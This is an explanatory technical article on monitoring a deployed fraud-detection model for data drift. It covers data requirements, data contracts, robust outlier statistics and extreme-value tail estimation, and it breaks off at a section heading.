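# Detecting Changes in a Deployed Model's Data by Checking It Against Requirements

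## What deployed models assume about their data, and how those assumptions fail

Machine-learning engineers check a deployed model's data against requirements by writing down what they expect of the data (which values are possible, how often a value may be missing, how the numbers are usually distributed) and comparing the arriving data with those expectations, usually once a day. They do this because a model keeps producing answers after its data changes, and those answers can be poor for weeks before anyone can notice.

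A model here is a program that uses known facts about a case to guess an unknown one. Engineers collect past cases whose answers are now known, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its guesses fit those answers well. Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, calls the known facts features and the answer a label. "Input" is a plainer word for a feature.

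Suppose a company uses a model to score 100,000 card payments a day for fraud. The model's inputs are the payment amount, the currency, the age of the customer's account, and the number of payments the customer has made in the last hour. It returns an estimated probability of fraud, and the company holds up the payments with the highest scores. The label, fraud or no fraud, comes later, often when a customer reads a card statement and complains.

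A distribution describes how often each value, or combination of values, occurs. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, and P(Y) is the distribution of the labels, which here is the share of payments that are fraudulent. P(Y|X) is the chance of fraud given particular inputs, and P(X,Y) is the distribution of inputs and labels together.

Before deploying the model, its builders test it on past payments kept out of training. The error rate they measure is an average over the distribution those payments came from, so it applies only to payments from the same distribution. Suppose the model misjudges 1 in 1,000 payments from accounts older than a month and 1 in 100 from newer accounts. If new accounts make up a tenth of the test payments, the test shows 190 mistakes per 100,000. If an advertising campaign then brings in customers and raises new accounts to 40% of payments, the model makes 460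 mistakes per 100,000, although its error rate on each kind of account hasn't changed.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The campaign caused a distribution shift, which is a difference between the production data the model receives in use and the reference data used for comparison. The reference data is usually the training data or data from an earlier period when the model worked well. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. The joint distribution can be factored in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y), and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, uses these factorizations to give the usual definitions.

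In a covariate shift ("covariate" is another word for input), P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The campaign is an example, because more payments come from young accounts, but a payment with given values of the four inputs is as likely to be fraudulent as before. In a label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, after a retailer leaks card numbers, the share of fraud might rise from 0.2% to 1% while fraudulent payments look much as they did before. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. For example, thieves might discover that small payments from old accounts get through, so that a combination of values that used to be safe no longer is. P(X) also changes slightly in this example, but when only 200 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, thieves can change their habits completely and barely affect the overall distribution of amounts. This makes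 concept drift hard to detect by monitoring only the inputs.

The changes described by these three definitions can occur together. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives an example in which doctors train a pneumonia model in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and in January the model flags 5%. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer, so this is a label shift. P(X) has also changed, because more X-rays show the disease, and so has P(Y|X), because a cough is a much stronger sign of pneumonia during an epidemic than it was in August.

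The same thing happens with the leaked cards. Suppose 40% of fraudulent payments and 1% of honest ones come after five or more payments in the previous hour.

| Per 100,000 payments | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 200 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent, with five or more in the last hour | 80 | 400 |
| Honest, with five or more in the last hour | 998 | 990 |
| Chance that a payment with five or more is fraud | 7.4% | 28.8% |

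A model with only this input would still give such payments a score of about 7% when the real risk is 29%. The change is a label shift because P(X|Y) stays fixed, which allows Lipton and colleagues to estimate the new rate of fraud and correct the model for it without new labels. They cite a rule of thumb that label shift is a reasonable assumption when the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. Fraud fits this fairly well for the burst of payments, which the thief produces, but less well for the age of the account, which may have existed for years before the theft.

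Real shifts often combine more than one kind. The company, for example, could easily have its campaign and its leak in the same month. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (2026) notes that researchers have criticised covariate shift and label shift as insufficient on their own for common problems, and studies a kind of shift in which one follows the other.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined which kind of change does the most harm in tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, as payment records do. The researchers mostly trained models on one American state or city and tested them on another. In 169 pairs of places, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and in 87% of those pairs a change in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the loss. They attribute these changes to missing inputs. A model trained in California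 to predict who earns over $50,000 lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. When the researchers added an input for English-language ability, the loss shrank to 2.1 points, so some apparent concept drift is a change in a variable nobody recorded.

That is a warning against watching P(X) alone, though perhaps a weaker one for payments, because the fraud model gets older in the same place rather than being moved to a new one such as Puerto Rico. In the one comparison across time that Liu and colleagues highlight, from 2010 to 2017, the pattern was reversed, and only 13% of the loss came from P(Y|X). A single comparison is thin evidence, but this one most resembles a deployed model's situation.

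### Changed customers or a broken table

All of these definitions describe the numbers that reach the model, and those numbers can change for two reasons. In a population change, the people or events behind the data have changed. In a pipeline change, they have stayed the same, but the software that collects and combines the data (the pipeline) has changed or broken.

A deployed model may use the number of payments a customer made in the last hour. To compute it, the company's software looks up the customer's identifier in a table of recent payments (a join) and fills in zero if it finds nothing. Suppose that one Monday, half of the counts that would normally be above zero come out as zero. Customers may have made fewer payments, or another team may have changed the format of the identifiers so that half of the lookups fail. The recorded column can be identical in both cases, and then no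 statistic computed from it can tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires other data, such as the day's total number of payments or a log of failed lookups.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Subscribers who listen less are more likely to leave, so if listening really has dropped, more of them will leave. If a failed join has instead replaced their activity data with zeros, their listening and their chance of leaving haven't changed. A model that relies on activity will give higher scores in both cases, but the higher scores are correct only if listening has dropped.

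With payments, the error is more dangerous because it can hide fraud. Half the time, a thief who has made twelve payments in an hour is now recorded as having made none. Payments with a recorded count of zero therefore include frauds that used to stand out, and the fraud rate among them rises. This is nominally concept drift, but as Leest and colleagues point out, the outcome's relation to the recorded inputs has changed while its relation to the true inputs has not.

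The right response depends on the cause. A population change may call for retraining, but a failed join needs to be repaired, because retraining on the faulty column would fit the model to the fault. Both causes can also occur in the same week. Leest and colleagues ran experiments that separate the effects of the two causes and found that methods which assume only one of them can fail badly.

### Inputs that other people control

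A pipeline can change without breaking. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), an account by Google engineers of why such systems are expensive to maintain, describes unstable inputs, whose meaning or behaviour changes over time. Some inputs are inherently unstable, such as the output of another model that updates on new data. Often, an input is unstable because another team controls its source. The team behind the fraud model, for example, does not run the service that supplies account ages, and the team that does can change it at any time.

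Even correcting an error in the data can make a model perform worse. Suppose the service has always started counting ten days after a customer registers, so that accounts look ten days younger than they are. The model has learned from those numbers that the risk of fraud drops sharply at a recorded age of 20 days, which is really 30. Then the other team finds the mistake and fixes it. An account that is really 25 days old used to be recorded as 15 and get a high score, but now it is recorded as 25 and passes. The recorded ages are now correct, but the model catches less fraud. Sculley and colleagues describe the general case, in which a signal that was previously wrong is silently fixed. One remedy they mention is to keep a frozen copy of the old signal until someone has vetted the new one. However, the copy goes stale, and somebody has to maintain two versions.

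A model can also fail when someone deletes an input it still uses. In an example from the same paper, a company switches to new product numbers but keeps the old ones as an extra input to the model. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, although the model still relies on them for some products.

Retraining after every such change probably works in most cases, but it can leave a downstream model less accurate even when the upstream model has improved. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a driving system in which one model estimates distances from a pair of cameras and other models use the estimates to find cars and pedestrians. When they cut the distance model's error from 1.28 to 1.21 and retrained the car detector on the new estimates, the detector's precision score fell from 39.91 to 38.75. This is probably because the new distance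 model was more accurate close to the camera but less accurate far away, where most cars are. The drop is small and comes from a single system, and Wu and colleagues accept that upstream improvements often do help.

### An input stuck at -1

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) presents Google's system for checking such data and describes an outage at Google that began when a small bug pinned an integer input to -1. Since -1 is a legal integer, nothing rejected it, and the model kept returning predictions, though less accurate ones. The production data also became training data for the next model, and the bad values again looked acceptable there.

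At the payment company, for example, a bug might set the account age to -1 for every payment made through the mobile app. At first the scores for those payments are erratic, because the training data contained almost no accounts with that value. At the next retraining, -1 becomes a common value that covers both new and old accounts, so the model gives them all roughly the average risk for mobile customers. The scores become stable again, but the model can no longer use account age to identify thieves who open an account on a phone and use it the same day.

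Retraining has made the fault harder to find. If the company uses last month's payments as reference data, that data now contains -1s too, so comparing it with today's payments shows nothing unusual. Fixing the bug will also cause trouble, because the model will start receiving real ages for mobile customers after having had little chance to fit them.

Zinkevich describes a slower version, in which a table that feeds a model stops updating. The system adjusts, and quality decays so gradually that engineers sometimes find tables months out of date. Google's Play app store once had a table that was six months stale. Refreshing that table alone raised the app install rate by 2%.

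### Why these failures are silent

A model can compute an output from any numbers of the right type, so whether a data fault causes an error message depends on the software around the model. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes a fault that caused errors in the newer version of the company's software but not in the older one. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, uses a model to score each request on whether it comes from a person or a bot. A change to database permissions filled the file that lists the model's inputs with duplicate entries. The newer software crashed because the number of inputs exceeded its limit. Visitors saw error pages, and an automated test detected the problem within about three minutes. The older software showed no errors but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots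 would have turned away real visitors.

The stuck account age is harder to notice than a score of zero for everybody, which is easy to spot on a chart. The company cannot count the model's mistakes either, because it does not yet know which payments were fraudulent. Finding out may take a manual investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback, in which the bank reverses the payment, and customers commonly have one to three months to dispute a payment. Suppose the model used to catch 160 of the day's 200 frauds and now catches 120. The company holds up about 1,000 payments a day, most of them honest, so a drop of 40 looks like normal daily variation. After sixty days the fault has let through 2,400 extra frauds, and many of the complaints have yet to arrive. The company does, however, have the inputs for all of each day's 100,000 payments on file the same evening.

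## Turning expectations about data into checkable requirements

The payment company can inspect all 100,000 of a day's payments the same evening, but this only helps if someone has already decided what the payments should look like. A data requirement is a stated condition that the data must meet for the company to rely on the model. For example, the company can turn the expectation "account ages should be sensible" into the requirement "account age is a whole number of days, zero or more, in at least 99.9% of payments." A program can check this requirement, and two people who run the check will get the same answer.

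### Where the expectations come from

Some expectations follow from what the values mean, so engineers can write them down before anyone collects data. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, argue that they should. One of their examples is a set of driving videos with 243 logical rules about which labels can go together. A traffic light, for instance, can't be red and green at once. Researchers trained six models on the videos without using the rules, and at least 89% of the predictions broke one or more rules. Some of the training labels also broke the rules by marking a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing. Payments have similar rules. Yen payments have no decimals, so if an amount is recorded as 1,250.50 yen, the amount or the currency is probably wrong.

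Other expectations depend on what the model is for. Giunchiglia and colleagues also describe early Covid-19 detectors whose developers used children's chest scans as the comparison group for scans of infected patients. The resulting models distinguished children from adults. Each scan could have passed any check on its own, because the problem was the age difference between the two groups. Requiring both groups to have similar ages would have caught it.

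The training data is another source of expectations. If the fraud model learned from payments in twelve currencies, nobody has tested it on a thirteenth. Developers sometimes record such limits in model cards and datasheets, short documents that describe a model or a dataset. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) examined 20 public examples and found that established templates for software requirements could turn this information into structured requirements.

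### The case for data requirements, and a dissent

Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, suggested that data requirements may become a separate class of requirements. Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a system must do and writing it down. For ordinary software, the requirements mostly concern the program, but a trained model's behaviour also depends on the examples it was trained on. Vogelsang and Borg therefore want specifications to cover how people collect the data, what format it has and what ranges its values fall in.

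Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry, for about an hour each. All four agreed that monitoring the data of a running system is essential. Vogelsang and Borg conclude that checking requirements has to continue during operation, because the real data may become different from the training data. They also recommend stating in advance which anomalies in the data could make the model behave unreasonably. This seems sensible, because a team that sets its limits only after seeing a strange number can easily persuade itself that the number is normal.

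One interviewee, a data scientist in the car industry with over 20 years' experience, thought specifying requirements on data was pointless, saying "You could try, but it won't help". On this view, data scientists have to make the most of whatever data they get.

A requirement can't change data that already exists, but it can determine how a company uses that data. If half of the company's old payments have no account age, for example, a requirement can determine whether the company trains on them. In production, the company can't make its customers behave as they did last year, but it can decide when to stop trusting the model's scores. If a colleague's software produces the data, the colleague may change the software to meet the requirement.

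The interviews contain evidence against the dissent. The same data scientist described models that looked good in development but were useless once deployed, because people had entered the data to do well under an incentive system. A requirement on collection, such as not using the records to judge the people who fill them in, would have addressed this problem. Another interviewee, who models loan losses, is already required to consider at least five years of data.

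Four interviews can show that a view exists, but not how common it is. Even if one data scientist in five held another objection, there would be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that none of four randomly chosen interviewees would mention it, and these four were not chosen at random.

*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey, which 188 practitioners in 25 countries completed in early 2022. About 70% named data quality among the critical qualities of their systems, and 57% counted aligning requirements with data among the hardest tasks. Almost 17% said their projects did not document requirements at all. The paper reports a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points for that last figure, which is far too narrow, since the usual formula gives nearly 6 points for 171 answers. Even that formula assumes a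 random sample, and the researchers recruited through partner companies and social media. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) reports more results from the same survey, including an estimate that teams monitor fewer than 40% of their deployed models.

These numbers are nearly five years old, and practice has probably improved since. They make it plausible that many teams lack written data requirements, but they don't show that teams with such requirements catch more faults. In *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a review of how development practice has changed, Alenezi (2026) similarly concludes that the direction of the wider movement to combine data and software engineering is well established, but its size is not.

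### Requirements for the fraud model

Requirements differ in how much data a program needs to check them. Some can be checked on a single payment. Others apply to a batch, which is the production data from one period (here, a day) checked together. Still others need several batches. The table gives an example of each kind for the fraud model, with invented thresholds.

| What the requirement covers | Requirement and threshold | Owner | Action on violation |
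|---|---|---|---|
| One record | Every payment arrives with all four inputs, each of the right type | Payments team | Apply a simple backup rule to that payment; alert the owner after 50 in a day |
| One input | Account age is zero or more in at least 99.9% of payments | Accounts team | Score affected payments with a backup model that ignores age; keep them out of training data |
| Relation between values | If the log shows an earlier payment by the same customer in the past hour, the count is at least 1, in 99% of such cases | Payments team | Repair the lookup; stop retraining until the counts are right |
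| A whole batch | The day has between 60,000 and 150,000 payments | Payments team | Look for missing or duplicated files before using the batch |
| Change between batches | The share of payments from accounts under 30 days old is within 5 percentage points of its average over the previous four weeks | Fraud-model team | Find the cause; keep scoring meanwhile |
| Freshness | The table of recent payments is at most 5 minutes old at scoring | Payments team | Switch to a backup model that ignores the count |

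The requirement on account age catches the bug that set it to -1 for mobile payments. Keeping those payments out of the training data also stops the next model from learning that -1 is normal. The requirement on the hourly count catches the failed join. Suppose 10,000 of a day's payments follow another payment by the same customer within the hour. A few will have a count of zero for harmless reasons, such as a short delay in updating the table, and the threshold allows 100 of these. If half the lookups fail, about 5,000 will have a count of zero. A real drop in customer activity would reduce the number of such payments but would not cause their counts to be zero, so this check can distinguish it from a failed join.

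The advertising campaign, which raised the share of new accounts from 10% to 40%, violates the requirement on change between batches. Nothing is broken, so the action is to investigate while the model keeps running. Sending 40,000 payments to a cruder backup would probably do more harm than the shift.

Each threshold is a first guess that the company should revise once it knows how much its data normally varies. A cap on the payment amount needs particular care because the right value depends on how large legitimate payments can get. Ownership also matters. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in nine organisations, most of them in the car industry. They heard that teams often own a source, a model or a check while nobody owns the whole chain. A defect can then pass through several stages that each look correct.

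The list also misses some changes. If thieves learn to make small payments from old accounts, those payments violate none of the six requirements. The accounts team's correction of ages that were ten days too low may not violate any either. Before the correction, accounts recorded as under 30 days old were actually under 40 days old. If payments are spread evenly across those 40 days of account age, the correction lowers the share of payments from "new" accounts from 10% to 7.5%, a change of 2.5 points, which is within the limit of 5.

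### Turning "representative" into a test

Some expectations are too vague to go into such a table. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) is based on ten interviews with people who work on safety-critical machine learning, mainly for vehicles and telecommunications. One interviewee recalled agreeing to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and then asking what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.

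"The training data should be representative" raises the same problem. To make it testable, the fraud team has to choose what the data should represent, which differences matter and how close a match is close enough. It might choose last month's payments and divide them into twelve groups, using three ranges of account age and four ranges of amount. It could then require each group's share of the training data to be between half and twice its share of last month's payments, which a program can check in seconds.

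The test doesn't check for differences outside the twelve groups, so the training data could contain no mobile payments and still pass. The test doesn't check the labels either, so data from before thieves changed their methods can also pass.

Matching shares can even work against the purpose of the original wish. Suppose one group makes up 0.1% of the 3 million payments in the training data, or 3,000 payments. At the usual fraud rate of 0.2%, that group contains six frauds, which is proportionate but too few to learn much from. Vogelsang and Borg interviewed someone who made a similar point about a disease with a single recorded case, and they concluded that requirements on quantity should concern the diversity of examples, not their number. The people Gopinath and colleagues interviewed had come to use "representative" to mean that the data covers the situations in which the system must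 behave safely. If the fraud team collects extra examples of rare frauds, it improves coverage but may fail its own test of matching shares. The team probably needs a second requirement that sets a minimum number of frauds per group.

Neither would reveal cases that never enter the data. Gopinath and colleagues report an example from a product owner who works with car crash data. The most severe crashes destroy the recording hardware, so a team can study 10,000 crashes and still lack the 10% that matter most, which the product owner says include 95% of the fatal accidents. Comparing the training data with new recordings would show a good match, because both lack the same crashes. The payment company has a similar gap if it refuses suspicious payments without investigating them, because it never learns which were honest.

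### Data contracts

The team that needs a requirement often can't enforce it, because another team produces the data. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the European Union. One, a data scientist working on disease prediction, said that upstream teams "don't always know what actually matters for the model" and so have trouble choosing suitable checks.

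A data contract is an agreement between the producer and users of some data about what the data will be like. In *Model-Driven Data Contracts for Digital Twin Services*, Zech and David (2026) formally define these contracts for digital twins, which are software models that mirror physical systems such as buildings. Their contract consists of a service *s*, a set of assumptions *A* about its inputs, and a set of guarantees *G* about its outputs. The service satisfies the contract if every run that meets *A* also meets *G*.

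In one example, a service forecasts a building's energy use. It assumes occupancy readings are at most 5 minutes old and at least 90% complete over the last 15 minutes, and weather data is at most 15 minutes old. If these assumptions hold, it guarantees a forecast accuracy of at least 0.95. If the weather data is an hour old and the forecast is poor, the service hasn't broken its contract, and the engineers know to look at the weather source. They can also check whether a data source's guarantees meet the service's assumptions before connecting the two. A source that guarantees weather data at most 10 minutes old is compatible with this service, but one that only guarantees data at most 30 minutes old is not.

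The split between *A* and *G* suits the fraud model because the company can check its assumptions about the inputs every evening, whereas checking a guarantee about the share of frauds caught would take months of complaints and chargebacks. But if a contract's assumptions leave out something that matters, the inputs can meet all of them and the model can still fail.

Some contracts cover much less. *MLOps with Microservices* (2025) describes a maritime system where teams exchange data through three data stores, with contracts that document the formats each team should expect. A format alone would not protect the fraud model from the corrected account ages, because 15 and 25 are both valid numbers of days. The contract also has to define what the number means. *A Governance Model for IoT Data in Global Manufacturing* (2026) includes meaning and units in a contract, along with a named owner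 and rules for deciding which changes are "breaking", meaning that users must adapt to them. The fraud team could ask for this clause: "Account age is the number of days since registration. Any change to how the accounts team calculates it is breaking and requires 30 days' notice." Writing this definition might also have exposed the ten-day error, since someone would have had to compare it with the code.

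Bitol's *Open Data Contract Standard (ODCS)* (2025) defines a common file format for such agreements, with sections for the schema (the machine-readable description of the data), quality, service levels and the people responsible. Version 3.1.0, released in December 2025, lets teams declare that each customer identifier in one table must exist in another, even if the database doesn't enforce this. It also lets them schedule checks of how late or incomplete the data is. With an identifier rule and a tool to run it, the payment company could detect the failed join at its source. The standard doesn't ensure that the accounts team keeps to the agreement or that anyone responds to the alerts.

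### Operational design domains

Engineers of automated vehicles and aircraft specify the conditions under which a function may be used, called its operational design domain. A carmaker might restrict a driving function to snow-free motorways in daylight, at speeds up to 110 km/h. For an aircraft function that finds the runway in camera images, the domain might consist of certain airports, a minimum visibility and a range of approach angles.

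The domain is a source of data requirements, as one of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees confirmed. If the domain includes rain, the training data must include rain too, and the system needs a way to detect snow during use if the domain excludes it. Engineers pair each condition with a measurement to detect when a car is leaving the domain. The car can compare its position with a map, its speed with the limit, and its light sensor reading with a minimum. When a condition is no longer met, the car prompts the driver to take over and slows to a stop if nobody responds.

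Snow covering the lane markings is harder to detect, because the car may have to recognise it from the same camera images that the driving function uses. If so, images that cause errors in the function may also cause errors in the check. Five of the ten people Heyn and colleagues interviewed had trouble defining measures and limits for checks during operation. One interviewee said that checks have to run on a car's limited computing power, and that passing results through a second opinion lowers the rate of correct detections. Another objected to relying on the monitor alone, saying that safety should come from the monitor and the model together.

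Requirements can also become circular. Heyn and colleagues list the design domain's dependence on the available data as one challenge. If a team defines its domain as whatever its data covers, it will always have sufficient data, but its product may not be useful.

The fraud model could have a similar domain, limited to card payments in the twelve currencies it was trained on, from customers in countries where the company has operated for at least a year. Payments outside this domain would go to the backup rule. The data can still change within the domain. The advertising campaign brought in only payments that the domain allows, but in very different proportions.

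### Standards and law

Standards define terms for data quality but give less help with setting thresholds. Vogelsang and Borg say that requirements engineers use ISO/IEC 25012, a 2008 standard that describes characteristics of data quality, less than the companion standard on system quality. In the car industry, five of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees said in 2023 that the safety standards at their companies gave no suitable guidance for developing machine-learning models. One of them noted that ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, sets failure rates for hardware but prescribes only processes for software.

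The European Union's AI Act turns some expectations about data into legal duties. Article 10 covers data governance for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the Act requires their training, validation and testing data to be appropriate and representative. These duties don't apply yet. A regulation amending the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. It postponed the rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to December 2, 2027, according to AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases.

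The payment company would first have to establish whether its fraud model counts as high-risk. If it does, the company will still have to decide what "representative" means for card payments, since the Act sets goals but leaves the method open. The Act's requirement for training data doesn't replace daily checks of production data, although the Act separately requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release.

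Wang and Groth found that companies struggle to turn such duties into engineering work. None of the organisations in their study had a unified set of tools for evaluating bias that would satisfy Article 10. Responsibility was often unclear too. One practitioner's team assumed the legal department was reviewing certain procedures, while the legal department thought the team was in control of them.

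## Exploring distributions to find rare and extreme values

The fraud team wrote its six requirements from what it already knew about payments. It can't write a requirement for a value nobody has thought of, and it hasn't yet decided how to limit the payment amount. To learn which values occur and how often, the team can use exploratory data analysis, which means counting, sorting and plotting the data before deciding what to require of it. Kang's university lecture slides, *Data Quality and Data Programming*, recommend using this analysis to learn each input's type, range and distribution, then writing down the resulting assumptions and checking them while the system runs.

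Vogelsang and Borg want a requirements engineer to involve the customer at this stage, because data scientists are deciding which data to exclude and which values count as outliers, meaning values far from most of the others. They see a risk that data scientists will make these choices only because they improve the model's results. Dropping the strangest payments, for example, might well raise the fraud model's test score, but it would also remove some of the fraudulent ones.

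### From simple counts to combinations

The team has a month of training data, containing 3 million payments, and starts by counting the rows and missing values for each day. If 2% of the month's account ages are missing, the missing values could be spread evenly across the month or come from a single day on which 60% were missing.

A histogram divides an input's range into intervals and shows the number of values in each as a bar. If 99% of payments are below 1,000 euros and the largest is 50,000, an ordinary histogram with bars 1,000 euros wide has one tall bar and 49 that are tiny or invisible. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the count by ten, a bar of 60 payments is visible beside one of nearly 3 million. A logarithmic horizontal axis spreads out the small amounts, so the team can see whether they form one group or several. But zero and negative numbers have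 no logarithm, and plotting software may leave them out without warning. The team has to count those values separately, or it could miss the account ages of -1.

A quantile is the value below which a given share of the data falls. Here 99% of payments are below 1,000 euros, 99.9% are below 2,660 and 99.99% are below 5,970. These high quantiles describe the tail, the rare and extreme end of the distribution, more reliably than the maximum, which depends on a single payment. *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation* (Mewald and Polyzotis, 2018), which announced a free Google data validation tool, compares the quantiles of fares on two days. The distributions were similar except for an outlier on the first day. Because the second day had only half as many records, the comparison used percentages instead of counts.

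The team then lists the most common exact values of each input, because software often replaces missing values with a fixed one. Kang's example is a missing phone number recorded as 9999-999999. Account ages might have a spike at about 20,800 days. Many computers count time from January 1, 1970, so if a registration date is missing and the software stores it as zero, the account appears to be almost 57 years old. This spike moves up by one day every day, so a rule that checks for a fixed number would miss it.

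Breaking the same counts down by subgroup often explains them. In the raw data, most amounts above 10,000 are in yen, and many are modest purchases, so the team converts amounts to euros before looking at the tail. Similarly, a spike at -1 might make up 3% of all account ages, but 10% of those from the mobile app and none of the rest.

Values that are each ordinary can also form a rare combination. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) plots the brain and body weights of 28 animal species, and three dinosaurs stand out because their brains are light for their bodies. In the payment data, suppose 1% of payments exceed 1,000 euros and 2% come from accounts opened the same day. If amount and account age were unrelated, about 20 of a day's 100,000 payments would have both properties. A count of 90 might mean that thieves are opening accounts to make large payments.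 A count of 3 might mean that the company limits what new customers can spend, and the team could turn that limit into a requirement.

Such tables grow quickly. Twelve currencies, four ranges of amount, three ranges of account age and three ranges of hourly count make 432 combinations, many of them with few payments or none. Images and texts have no short list of values to tabulate, so they need other methods.

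### Why the mean and standard deviation miss extreme values

A common rule flags any value more than 2.5 or 3 standard deviations from the mean. Rousseeuw and Hubert show how it fails with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If someone records 6.31 as 63.1, the mean rises from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value is then 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, so a limit of 2.5 doesn't catch it, an effect statisticians call masking. A larger error would also go undetected, because no value in a set of *n* can be more than (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.79 for five values.

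The median, the middle value after sorting, is 6.28 even with the error. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is a matching measure of spread. It is based on each value's distance from the median (0.01, 0.06, 0.03, 56.82 and 0). The median of those distances, 0.03, is multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation when the data is bell-shaped. The MAD is 0.044 with or without the error, and the wrong value lies 1,277.5 MADs from the median. Both measures stay usable as long as fewer than about half of the values are bad.

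In a batch of 100,000 payments, a few huge errors can mask other extreme values, though not themselves. Suppose amounts have a mean of 100 euros and a standard deviation of 250, and a bug records ten payments as a million euros each. The standard deviation rises to about 10,000. The rule catches the ten errors but misses a payment of 20,000, which it would have flagged without the bug. Errors mask themselves in a large batch only if they are common. If software fills in 15% of account ages as 99,999, those ages are about 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, and a limit of 2.5 catches none of them.

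The median and MAD also have problems with payments, because amounts are skewed, with many small values and a long tail of large ones. Suppose the median is 40 euros, 1% of payments exceed 1,000, and the logarithms of the amounts are roughly bell-shaped. A limit of 2.5 MADs then flags everything above about 150 euros, which is one payment in six. Applying the rule to the logarithms raises the limit to about 1,270 euros, which only 0.6% of payments exceed. About 90% of the hourly payment counts are zero, so their median and MAD are both zero, and the rule would require dividing by zero. A plain table of counts works better for that input.

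### What a random sample leaves out

Analysts often explore a random sample because it is quicker to plot and read than the full data, but a sample can miss rare values. If 1 in 10,000 payments is of a certain kind, the chance that a random sample of 5,000 payments contains none of that kind is (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 61%. A 95% chance of including at least one takes about 30,000 payments, because 0.9999^*n* is about 0.05 when *n* is 30,000. For any rare case, the sample size needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the case's rate.

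The full month contains about 300 such payments. A computer can sort all 3 million rows quickly, so the team only needs to sample when people will read the records. In addition to that sample, they should read the payments with the 100 largest and 100 smallest values of each input, and some payments from each subgroup.

Even the full data can miss rare cases. If a certain case never appears in a month of 3 million payments, the same approximation gives a plausible upper limit of 1 in a million on its rate. At 100,000 payments a day, the case could still occur once every ten days. The calculation assumes that cases arrive independently. A type of fraud that comes in waves could be absent for a month and then appear fifty times in a day.

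### Estimating the tail with peaks over threshold

Sometimes the company needs to know how often to expect payments larger than almost any it has recorded. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with this. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with the North Sea storm of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Afterwards, scientists had to work out how high a dike must be so that waves would almost never exceed it.

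The peaks-over-threshold method ignores the bulk of the data. The analyst chooses a high threshold *u*, keeps only the values above it, and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. Under mild conditions, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution if the threshold is high enough, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give the formula, which for a payment amount *X* leads to

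P(*X* > *x*) = P(*X* > *u*) × (1 + ξ(*x* − *u*)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how large the excesses typically are, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is positive, very large values are fairly common. If ξ is zero, the last factor becomes exp(−(*x* − *u*)/σ), an exponential tail, which thins out much faster. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible value.

Suppose 1% of payments exceed a threshold of 1,000 euros, and the fit gives a scale of 500 and a shape of 0.3. A payment of 10,000 is 9,000 above the threshold, or 18 times the scale. Multiplying 18 by 0.3 and adding 1 gives 6.4, and 6.4^(−1/0.3) is about 0.002. Multiplying this by the 1% gives about 2 payments in 100,000, or two a day at 100,000 payments a day. With an exponential tail of the same scale, the factor is exp(−18), which gives about 1.5 payments in 10 billion, or one every 180 years. A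 team that assumed an exponential tail would treat every payment above 10,000 as an error.

The team can check the fit by raising the threshold. If the distribution is right, the shape stays the same and the scale grows by ξ times the increase in the threshold. At a threshold of 2,000 euros, the scale should therefore be 800. The average excess should rise from 714 euros above the first threshold to 1,143 above the second. With an exponential tail, it would be 500 euros at both thresholds.

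### How uncertain the shape is

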